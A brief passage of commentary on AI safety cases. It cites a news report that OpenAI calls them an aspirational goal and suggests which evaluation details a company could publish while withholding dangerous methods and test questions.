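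OpenAI calls safety cases an "aspirational north star" and acknowledges that it is hard to make them as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power, according to The Indian Express's *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*. Even an imperfect safety case would give outsiders specific claims to challenge. Before publishing one, a company could remove dangerous methods and test questions but keep the number of runs, the hours testers spent and the model version they used.
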